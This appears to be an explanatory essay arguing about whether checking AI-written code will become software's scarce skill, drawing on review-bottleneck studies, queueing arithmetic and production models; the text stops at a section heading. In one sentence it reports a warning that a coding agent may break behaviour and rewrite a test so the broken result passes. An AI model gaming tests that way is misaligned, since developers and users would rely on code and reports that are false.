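# Why verifying AI-generated code and specifications may become the scarce skill in software work

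## How software is checked, and the argument that checking will be scarce

Software developers have always spent part of their time checking that their code is right. AI systems now write a large and growing share of code. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, alone or with a developer watching. Agents produce code, specifications and documentation faster than people can read them. Some economists and engineers conclude from this that checking software, rather than writing it, will become the skill that the industry lacks and pays for.

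Checking is several different activities, spread over the life of a change, and they catch different mistakes.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop's customer-service staff want buyers to be able to cancel an order until it ships. They file a request, called an "issue" on GitHub, a platform where developers store and discuss code. Someone then decides whether the change is worth making. That decision is already a check, though only on whether the work should be done, and it used to be strict because programmers' time was expensive. Harjot Gill, whose company CodeRabbit sells AI code review, says "That gate is gone" in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026).

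The next step is to write a specification, which states what the software must do, in prose, as tests or in formal logic. The shop's specification might let a buyer cancel any order whose status is not yet "shipped" and require the refund to go to the original card. Reviewing the specification with the people who asked for the software can reveal gaps and vague wording, but not a need that nobody remembers to mention. As an example of vague wording, NASA's software engineering handbook gives "The software shall process data quickly", which nobody can test, and replaces it with a requirement to process 1 GB of satellite data within 10 seconds.

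A developer then writes the code. A compiler translates it into a form the machine can run, and a linter flags suspicious patterns without running it. Together they catch misspelled names and mismatched types within seconds. Neither has information about what a refund should be, so code that refunds the wrong amount passes both checks.

A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. One test might cancel an unshipped order and check that the buyer gets a refund, while another cancels a shipped order and checks that the request is refused. Tests catch mistakes on the inputs somebody thought of, so they miss a bug that appears when a buyer presses the button twice, unless somebody wrote a test for that. They also find nothing when they share a wrong assumption with the code, as the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura points out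 in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The engineer Addy Osmani warns in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that an agent may break some behaviour and then rewrite the test so that the broken result passes.

Once the tests pass, the developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. In code review, someone else reads the changes and either approves them or asks for revisions. A reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a clumsy design or a missing permission check that would let one buyer cancel another's order. Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the system through the team. But reviewers get tired, and some faults are very hard to spot by reading code. De Moura notes that Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, went unnoticed through two years of code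 review. Reviewers can also miss a requirement that nobody wrote down, because no line of code reflects it.

After approval, somebody merges the change (accepts it into the main body of code), and the team later packages that code into a release, the numbered version that users receive. Use then becomes another check. Monitoring shows crashes, a developer can revert (undo) the merge, and users find the remaining faults. Suppose the shop's warehouse staff pack a box in the morning, but the order's status changes to "shipped" only when the courier scans the box in the evening. All afternoon, buyers can cancel, collect a refund and still receive the box. The compiler, the tests and the reviewer found no fault because the code did what the specification said. Someone from the warehouse could have spotted the problem in the specification if asked.

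### Verification and validation

The warehouse example shows the difference between what engineers call verification and validation. Verification establishes that code does what its specification requires. Validation establishes that the specification matches people's intent, whether or not anyone wrote it down. NASA sums up verification as "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that the "right product is built". "Checking" here means both.

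NASA's Mars Polar Lander, launched in January 1999, was probably lost because of an omission in its software requirements. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor, and the software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the craft would not tip over. Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* recounts the most likely course of events. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the requirements did not mention it, so the software's designers did not allow for it. When the software began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, it treated the false signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. Testers who compared the code with those requirements clause by clause would have found nothing about leg deployment to test. In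 most of the accidents Leveson examined, the components worked as specified.

The same lander also had ordinary verification errors. NASA's lessons-learned database records mission-critical logic errors in the lander's flight software that went unnoticed because the test programme had gaps, and it recommends testing against the full operating range of parameters. Wider tests would have caught those errors, but no amount of testing against the same requirements would have caught the touchdown fault.

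### Three generations of AI tools

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) divide AI coding tools into three generations. For checking, the important difference is how far each tool gets from request to release before a person looks at the result. Autocomplete, which spread with GitHub Copilot from June 2022, proposes code as the developer types, and the developer reads each suggestion as it appears. Supervised agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, the agent edits several files, runs the tests and tries again, and the developer watches and approves the changes. Agents that work alone followed within months. A developer assigns one an issue and later receives a finished pull request. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work supervised or alone, so the line between the last two generations is blurry.

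By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks, unlike most real work, are self-contained and well specified.

When an agent works alone, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A human author has weighed alternatives and can explain the choice. An agent also reasons about the task, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the change is ready, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change from the code alone.

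### The argument in five premises

Osmani observes that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it, so review kept pace. Agents now write code faster than people can read it, and in the first half of 2026 several writers drew similar conclusions from this change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that "human verification bandwidth" is becoming the limit on growth across the whole economy. The paper uses "verification" loosely, to include validation and taking responsibility. De Moura, who created Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, argues that AI is speeding up software production more than our ability to verify it. Osmani calls review the most leveraged skill in software. The open-source developer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that the bottleneck is the person accountable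 for the code, because machines cannot be held accountable.

None of them lays it out in steps, but the argument they roughly share needs five premises:

1. Output grows faster than the capacity to check it.
2. Unchecked output is worth little.
3. No machine check can cheaply replace the human part of checking.
4. The supply of people who can check grows slowly.
5. What is both scarce and necessary gains value.

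Any one of these could be false while the other four are true.

Code outpaces checking only while nobody limits how much is submitted. Ronacher reasons that, as in any queue, when work arrives faster than people can finish it, the backlog grows until someone slows the inflow. Some projects do this. Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. A company could likewise cap the number of changes its agents may submit, and its reviewers would then keep up without the company training more of them.

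Whether unchecked code is worthless depends on what happens when it breaks. Demirer and colleagues' model of software production assumes that it is worthless where AI output needs review, so the usable amount is the smaller of what the AI produces and what people have time to review. If reviewers can get through ten changes a day, an agent that produces a thousand has contributed ten. That assumption fits a payment system much better than a prototype that its author will delete next week. Osmani argues that the need for review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people must understand it. Someone working alone on a program without users can put off review with little harm, provided that the tests really check the code.

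Engineers dispute the premise about machine checks more openly than the others. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describes a debate between two imagined futures and finds both "rooted in folk wisdom". In the first, people stay firmly inside the review process, and in the second, agents merge code without them. Some engineers already work in a way close to the second. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that a team at OpenAI built an internal product with no hand-written code. Team members may review pull requests but do not have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships around 40 pull requests a day alone and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and runs an automated gate before each merge.

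If arrangements like these spread to software that many people depend on, the argument fails at this step, however slowly the supply of reviewers grows. But they are weaker evidence for full automation than they first appear, because Chen still does the thinking about intent, only earlier. And as the OpenAI team's agents produced more, the team ran short of human capacity to try out the product and judge whether it worked. Lopopolo calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource". In response, the team gave the agents access to the product's screens and logs so that they could take over more of this work. Automating code review seems to have moved the team's shortage from reading code towards judging the product, which is closer to validation.

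The number of capable checkers might also grow faster than the argument assumes. Catalini and colleagues expect expertise to decline because beginners learn by doing the routine work that agents now do. But they also propose AI-driven practice as a quicker way to train experts. If it works, the shortage would end without agents producing any less.

Finally, even a real and lasting shortage of checking may not benefit the people who check software. A company may skip the checks when its customers or the public bear most of the damage, and Catalini and colleagues argue that this can make releasing unverified work rational for the company. Or the money may go to whoever insures the software or sells the checking tools, while reviewers work longer hours for the same salary.

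### Hours, skill and accountability

People who call checking scarce may mean that reviewers have too little time, that few people have the skill, or that somebody must take responsibility for the result. These meanings are easy to confuse, but they lead to different expectations.

If the only shortage is of time, many developers could review code, but none has the time. Queues grow and reviewers approve changes hastily. Managers can fix this by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, which should be easy when agents do the writing, or by having teams submit fewer changes. An AI reviewer that reliably handled half of the pull requests would help immediately. Pay for reviewing would rise briefly, if at all, because any competent developer could do it.

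If the shortage is one of skill, adding reviewers clears the queue but bugs still get through, because the new reviewers cannot tell a sound change from one that only looks sound. Employers would then compete for the people who can, and the pay gap between them and other developers would probably widen until more of them were trained. AI reviewers would help only as far as their judgement matched the experts'. Osmani's claim about skill depends on this kind of shortage, and long review queues alone are not evidence of it.

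Accountability can be scarce even where checking is quick and easy. Osmani wants a person to own every merge because nobody can page a model at 3 a.m. or hold it responsible for what it shipped. Ronacher says the responsible person was the bottleneck before agents arrived and will remain so as long as that person is responsible. Even a perfect AI reviewer would not reduce this shortage. Signs of it would be named owners for each change, demand for insurance and warranties on software, and pay that compensates for risk more than for skill at reading code. Individual engineers might still not benefit. Ronacher recalls that in the textile industry, responsibility for a bad piece of cloth moved from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. Software companies could take on responsibility in the same way, and an engineer's signature would then be worth little more than it is now.

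## Whether code is arriving faster than companies can review it

Many people who build software already believe that output is growing faster than the capacity to check it. GitLab surveyed 1,528 professionals, and IT Brew reports that 85% of them thought AI had moved the bottleneck away from writing code. One developer interviewed in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimates that reviewing an AI-written change by hand takes "three to four times as long" as generating it. These are opinions, and GitLab has a commercial interest in the survey result because it sells tools for the steps after writing code. The developer's ratio also doesn't show that reviewers are falling behind, because a team that submits few changes can still review them all.

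Two studies from 2026 use work records to measure how many code changes arrive, how much reviewing companies do, and what happens to the changes their reviewers cannot get to. One follows a single company in detail, and the other compares several hundred.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the company pays for AI coding tools without limiting their use and many of its code repositories are new, the paper treats the company's gains as an upper bound for the industry.

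The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design to estimate how much of the growth in output came from AI. Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests a month before starting to use AI and 26 afterwards. The target or a busy season might explain some of that increase. If colleagues whose AI use did not change went from 20 to 22 over the same months, the researchers subtract the colleagues' increase of 2 from the developer's 6 and attribute the remaining 4 to AI. The design is called "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers can make many such comparisons at different dates. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The adopters' output showed no upward trend before they started, which supports the assumption. But a keen developer might have begun working differently in the same month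 for other reasons.

Output per developer rose by about 12% when the developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised output per developer by about 50%. The size of the effect is uncertain, and one of the stricter statistical methods finds no significant average effect.

Reviewers have to deal with every pull request, whether AI, hiring or the target produced it. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of developers who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read more than doubled.

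The company's figures on review are before-and-after counts with no comparison group. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive human reviews, defined as those in which the reviewer wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39% to about 21% of pull requests. Approvals without any comment stayed at around half.

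Percentages of a total that has tripled can mislead. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 the company had about 310 a year later, and applying the shares to those totals gives a rough count:

| What the pull request received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Only a silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

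People at the company did about two-thirds more substantive reviewing than before. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The typical developer commented on only three pull requests a month, while a few very busy reviewers commented on far more. This suggests that the company's careful reviewing depended heavily on those few, and that the typical developer had time to review more, so managers could perhaps have asked for it. However, the company's target counted merged pull requests, so developers who spent a morning reading a colleague's code did not raise their own count. The researchers recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

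Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled while the number of reviews with comments stayed flat and the changes grew longer. Hurried reviewing would produce this pattern. Whether a reviewer comments is an imperfect measure of care, though, because a reviewer may study a change for an hour and find nothing to say, and a comment may concern only a variable name.

### Hundreds of companies

A company with unlimited AI tools and a public target is unusual. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study a much wider group. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records combine GitHub activity with data from calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them as finished, so the two economists can follow work past the coding stage.

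They also use a staggered difference-in-differences design, but they compare firms rather than developers, setting those that adopted AI tools early against those that adopted them late or never. A firm usually needs security and legal approval and a trial before it buys such tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the time this takes varies for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

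Chen and Stratton's results have changed as their data grew. A preliminary version, which Jellyfish describes as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and distinguishes coding assistants, such as autocomplete, from agents. Assistants raised the number of pull requests by 5%, which could be due to chance, and agents raised it by 23%. They traced a bottleneck in review to the agents. They found no significant increase in finished tasks and ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

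In November they revised the paper again, with data up to August 2026 on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopts agents, its developers add 44% more lines of code, submit 35.7% more pull requests and finish 13.7% more tasks. The increase in finished tasks is only borderline significant, and it is above the ceiling given in the August version. Better agents in the added months may account for the change, though the set of firms changed too. In both versions code grows much faster than finished work, and Demirer and colleagues find a similar gap in other data.

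Review has become slower. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes wait 59.9% longer before a reviewer starts, and the review itself takes 58.5% longer. (These are separate estimates, so the parts do not have to add up to the whole.) Reviewers also write 38.6% more comments per change. Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms devote to coding fell by 22.7%, while the labour devoted to review rose by 43.4%.

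Review labour thus grew somewhat more than the number of pull requests and almost exactly as much as the number of lines. If the estimates are comparable, reviewers spend about as much effort on each line as they did before agents. This counts against the simplest version of the premise, in which the amount of code increases rapidly while the capacity to review it stays fixed. The typical firm in this sample moved people to review work, but an open-source project that depends on volunteers can't order them to move as a manager can.

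Some of the congestion also arises outside human review. CircleCI, which runs companies' automated tests, examined 28 million runs. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the volume of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main body of code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A change that keeps failing its tests may never reach the main code, even when reviewers are available.

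### Why delay grows faster than volume

Long delays can appear even when capacity nearly matches the work. Suppose one reviewer can get through 10 changes a day on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, changes arrive at random moments, some take longer to review than others, and the reviewer takes them in order of arrival. The mean time a change spends in the system, including both the wait and the review, is then:

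**mean time in days = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)**

With 8 arrivals a day, the average delay is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. With 9.5 arrivals, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days. A 19% increase in arrivals therefore quadruples the delay. Each review still takes a tenth of a day on average, but the wait before it starts grows from 0.4 to 1.9 days.

The delay grows so sharply because the reviewer has less spare time to catch up after several changes arrive together. With 8 arrivals a day, the reviewer has capacity for 2 more, so a backlog of four extra changes takes about two days to clear. With 9.5 arrivals a day, the spare capacity is only half a change a day. The same backlog then takes about eight days to clear, and more changes may well pile up before then. At 10 arrivals a day or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing.

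A long delay is therefore weak evidence of a large shortage of reviewing capacity. If 9.5 changes arrive each day, the company could bring the delay back to half a day by raising its capacity from 10 changes a day to 11.5, an increase of 15%. Holding back 1.5 changes a day would have the same effect.

Review slowed down at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, even though review labour grew at least as fast as the number of pull requests. The formula alone does not explain this, because it predicts a shorter delay if arrivals and capacity both grow by a third. Rework is one likely reason. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, and a change that goes back to its author has to wait for a reviewer a second time.

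Another reason is that a company has many review queues. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. Each part of a system therefore has only a few likely reviewers. For example, two reviewers might each be able to review 10 changes a day, but only in their own part of the system. If each receives 8 changes a day, the mean delay is half a day. If one receives 9.5 and the other 6.5, the total is the same, but the mean delay across all the changes rises to 1.3 days because the reviewer with spare time cannot help the other.

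Agents probably do add more review work for some people than for others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant. The people who knew the newer code would have received most of the extra review work.

Woodruff concludes that companies cannot fix the bottleneck just by hiring, because their capacity for review depends on how many people understand each piece of the system. The 82.8% figure alone doesn't establish this. It shows that teams prefer reviewers who know the code, but it doesn't measure how much worse a newcomer would have done. If familiarity is the limit, companies are short of people who know their code, more than of hours or general skill. An excellent reviewer hired from outside would need some months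 to gain the familiarity that a mediocre one who has worked on the system for years already has. That familiarity is also worth most to the company that owns the code, so it gives an engineer less bargaining power elsewhere than a general talent for review would.

### Thinner review in one study, slower review in the other

Reviewers at the 655 firms took longer and commented more. After reading this, Woodruff, who summarized the November paper, withdrew an earlier claim that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp when output triples. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, where volume did triple, much of the review became thin or disappeared.

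The size of the increase probably explains much of this difference. Pull requests rose by about 36% at firms that adopted agents and by 210% at the single company. A firm can handle a third more pull requests by moving some labour from coding to review. Reviewing three times as many with the same care would take three times the effort. The company had also promised to double its output, and because that target rewarded merging, it was easy to approve pull requests without comment.

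The findings are also less contradictory than they appear, because careful review slowed down at that company too. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was introduced, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, and reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them. Before volume rose sharply, nine out of ten changes with a substantive review went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That limit rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026.

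Across all merged changes, with or without substantive review, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell. It fell because a growing share of the company's changes skipped substantive human review and moved quickly, even as the changes that people examined closely took longer. The longer delays and additional comments at the 655 firms do not rule out the same split at some of them. Of those firms, 79.1% have adopted AI review tools, although people still do most of the reviewing. Beyond these samples, Osmani cites GitHub figures that put the share of reviews on the platform involving an agent at more than one in five.

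The order of events at the single company suggests another possibility, that companies may review slowly and thoroughly at first, then resort to thin review when they will no longer put up with the delay. Delays there grew through 2025 as changes arrived faster than reviewers could handle them, and shrank in 2026 as more changes bypassed substantive review. Late in the period, the company also began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. One company's history cannot establish this pattern. A better test would be to group the 655 firms by how long they have used agents and compare the share of changes on which no person comments.

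Woodruff suspects that the companies in the November sample, which pay for engineering analytics, are more disciplined than most. If so, other companies could be reviewing code less thoroughly than those in the sample.

### What reverts and bug reports miss

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly overall and did not increase for developers who took up AI. If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers should have had to undo more changes. Across the firms Chen and Stratton studied, bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Since those developers also finished somewhat more tasks, bugs per finished task may have fallen. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

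Revert counts are less informative about slower or better-hidden damage. A revert means somebody noticed a fault and found it easiest to remove the whole change. If the developer repairs the fault with a new pull request instead, the revert count stays the same. At the company with the target, one estimate found that pull requests that fixed bugs grew by 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

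The researchers looked for repairs made soon after a merge. In the week after an AI-authored change, the developer behind it was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely, by nearly the same margin, to open a new feature there. This suggests that the developer was busier, not that the change was worse. The test is coarse because the researchers counted only fixes by that developer and did not know which files each fix touched.

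The number of reverts can rise even as their share of pull requests falls. By the same kind of estimate, reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests. A smaller proportion of the company's changes were therefore bad, but its customers may still have run into more bad changes.

Other faults take a long time to surface. Nobody reverts a security hole until somebody finds it, and needlessly complicated code may cause no trouble until a developer has to modify it a year later. The share of AI-authored pull requests at the company rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. Reverts are also a poor guide to failures of validation. The online shop that refunded orders already packed in the warehouse would have had no reason to revert anything until somebody noticed that customers were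 receiving both the goods and a refund.

Bug reports are also an imperfect measure, because they miss problems that nobody notices or reports, and a simple count gives a misspelled label the same weight as a day-long outage. Woodruff points out that the November paper contains no data on production incidents, such as outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for all AI-generated code. But one engineer's account is weak evidence of how common such outages are.

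The flat revert rate may also count against the view that review is becoming more valuable. Perhaps the human reviews that the company gave up had not been catching many of the faults that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewers caught them just as well. In that case, the company lost little by reducing human review, even as the load per reviewer doubled. To distinguish this from damage that the revert rate doesn't show, a company could randomly assign similar changes to AI review alone or to both AI and human review, then track incidents and reverts in both groups for a year or more.

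### What faster review could be worth

Chen and Stratton also use a model of software production to simulate the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases are equivalent to annual growth of roughly 10% and 35%.

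Output levels off in the first scenario once reviewers have no time left. The simulation is a good illustration of how much could depend on review, but it is not evidence that the bottleneck will last, because the economists assume the pace of review and vary it. Agents have also been in wide use for less than two years, which is a short record for a five-year projection.

The larger figure also does not show that human reviewers will become more valuable. Review could speed up because companies train more reviewers, but also because developers submit smaller changes, tests improve, or AI takes over part of the work. Some of these would reduce the demand for human review.

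Woodruff worries most that the gap between 57.8% and 341.4% will tempt executives to make review look faster. A company can raise the limit below which changes pass automatically, or reward teams for short approval times. Either step can lower the average approval time even if people understand changes no faster than before, and a manager who watches only that average cannot tell whether they do. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer review.

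## Why far more code has produced little more finished software

The argument's second premise is that unchecked output is worth little. If so, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software wherever people can check no more than before. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by following developers' work from lines of code to released software. They found that code had increased far more than released software, but it is harder to show that a shortage of checking is the cause.

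### From lines of code to releases

The study covers more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub. The researchers dated each developer's first use of an AI tool from public traces and Microsoft's usage records. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so they treated a developer's first change to such a file as the start of use.

They then paired each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. For example, they might pair someone who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with a developer who submitted a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made about as many commits in the preceding 11 weeks. A commit is a saved set of related changes, usually smaller than a pull request. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable, because some who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The main estimates cover weeks 21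 to 30 after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting.

| Change in output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

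The last column counts only what the agents produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. The researchers add up the effects of all the tools and get 180% more commits and 30% more releases. Agents working alone add nothing to the 30%, because they cannot release software.

Developers may take up a new tool just when they are about to work harder, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine. Commits rose by 23% among Docker's adopters, far less than the 109% for supervised agents. But releases rose by 12%, more than half the 20% for supervised agents. Docker may really help people release software, so this doesn't prove that the 20% is too high, but it makes the effect on releases much less certain than the effect on commits.

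### How review limits output in the model

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with their model of software production, in which AI output that needs review counts only as far as people have time to review it:

**usable AI output = min(a, φh)**

Here *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and *φ* is the amount they can review per unit of time. For example, a team that reviews two changes an hour for five hours a day can use at most ten changes a day, even if its agents produce 1,000.

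The paper assumes this, the strictest form of the second premise, without estimating φ or comparing reviewed code with unreviewed code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts did not rise when human review became rarer, which suggests that unreviewed code often has some value.

The other part of the model describes how work moves through the stages in the table. Lines go into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage below with more human effort. The model's central number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of human effort. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like delivery vans and drivers. A firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh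 van, but another driver becomes more valuable as more vans stand idle.

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by:

**[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next stage initially depends on the one below it. If θ is 0.5, 1% more input from below raises output by about 0.5%. The exponent ρ is σ converted to the form the formula needs.

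### What more code adds at one stage

The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If we assume for illustration that θ = 0.5 and the amount of code doubles, A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The bracket becomes 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so doubling the code increases output by 21%.

| Code multiplied by | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.25 | Output multiplied by, if σ = 1 |
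|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 8.41 (an increase of 741%) | 1.259 | 2.90 |
| infinity | 1.260 | infinity |

(At σ = 1 the formula reduces to A^θ, which here is the square root of A.)

With σ at 0.25, the first doubling brings most of the possible gain. Beyond that, human effort limits output and becomes more valuable. A 10% increase in human effort would have raised output by 4.5% before the doubling, but raises it by 8.7% afterward. Plentiful code could therefore make checking more valuable, though reviewers may not receive that extra value as higher wages.

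The researchers' own estimate of θ is 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to about 1.59. But code passes through five further stages before release, and some of the gain is lost at each. Applying the formula five times gives a ceiling of about 9% more releases, however much code a tool writes. Autocomplete's 10% increase is close to that. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the ceiling, and pull requests by 65%, compared with the formula's prediction of about 20%. The researchers suggest that agents also help at the later stages, for example by summarising changes for review. If so, AI has already begun to reduce the human limits that the formula treats as fixed.

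The value of 0.25 is uncertain. The researchers chose σ and θ to fit results for autocomplete, mostly from 2022, and assumed that both are the same at every stage. They call the outcome suggestive. Autocomplete is the one tool to which the review formula does not apply, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion while typing. The estimate therefore concerns how well extra code can replace later human work of every kind, and does not isolate what happens when people fail to review an agent's output.

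### What the units hide

Much of the gap appears at the first step, between lines and files, and lines of code are a poor unit. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) lists them among the flawed measures of whether AI makes developers more productive. Agents tend to write wordier code than people do, so the same feature may take more lines. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordier code can't explain the gap for autocomplete, because the developer decides what to accept. They add that it can't explain the differences among commits, pull requests and releases either. Their reply is fair for the later stages, but the steep first drop strongly influences the estimate of σ, because a low σ is what makes the formula lose most of the gain at the first step.

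The percentages also give a lot of weight to people who wrote little before, because the study averages each developer's own percentage change. Someone who goes from 20 lines a week to 400 counts as an increase of 1,900%. When the researchers split developers into tenths by their earlier output, lines rose by about 13,000% in the lowest tenth and fell by 3% in the highest, whose work probably takes up a large share of reviewers' time. Releases also did not increase in the tenth that had released most often.

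Among Docker adopters, lines of code also rose much more than releases, by 183% compared with 12%. Docker writes no code, so part of the gap seen with AI tools probably comes from the measures themselves.

A count can also stay flat because each unit has grown. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found that commits made with coding agents are larger than those people write alone. A developer who writes four times as much code, in commits four times as large, makes the same number of commits even though no work has been lost.

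The release measure has the same problem. For each week, the study counts how many of a developer's recent projects issued at least one release. A release with ten new features counts as much as a release with one, and a team that publishes every second Friday will show no increase, however much it adds to each release. The estimate also leaves out developers who had no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, who make up most of the sample, so it misses people who released their first program because AI made it possible.

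### Whether review explains the gap

Even with perfect units of measurement, a gap between code and releases would not show that review was the obstacle. Before a release, somebody has to decide what belongs in it, test the product as a whole, settle the design, and write the release notes. Some of this work is verification or validation, but much of it is neither. If one person prepares every release and is free only on Fridays, the number of releases will lag behind the code even when review is instant.

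How the researchers collected their data makes this problem worse. For work outside the agents' own pull requests, they counted only commits on each project's main branch, the accepted version of the code. The 741% increase therefore consists of lines already on that branch, either because somebody approved them or because no approval was required. Changes waiting for approval cannot explain why those lines grew so much faster than releases. The cause must be later work, the units being compared, or how much of the new code users needed.

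Mert Demirer's own remarks, reported in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, also suggest that review is not the only obstacle. Demirer attributes the results to workflows designed before AI, and suggests moving people to the end of the process, where they merge projects, release finished products and maintain them. Eastwood also mentions cutting red tape around approvals. A company that made these changes might release more software without anyone getting better at checking code.

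Chen and Stratton's firm data are better evidence about review because they record how long changes wait for a reviewer. They also show a much smaller gap between code written and work finished. Lines of code grew about three times as much as finished tasks at their firms, compared with nearly 37 times as much as releases in the GitHub data. These ratios are only roughly comparable because the two studies measure different things. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the GitHub gap as typical of companies.

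Many public repositories belong to hobbyists or volunteers, who may have no customers waiting and no reason to publish more often. Companies have deadlines, but they may also require more approvals. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, the researchers' method identified only 24% of the people who used agents that work alone, because the rest used them only in private repositories. Among those it did identify, 73% of their use was public. The study therefore describes developers who work in the open well, but leaves out most of the others.

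### More apps, but no more use

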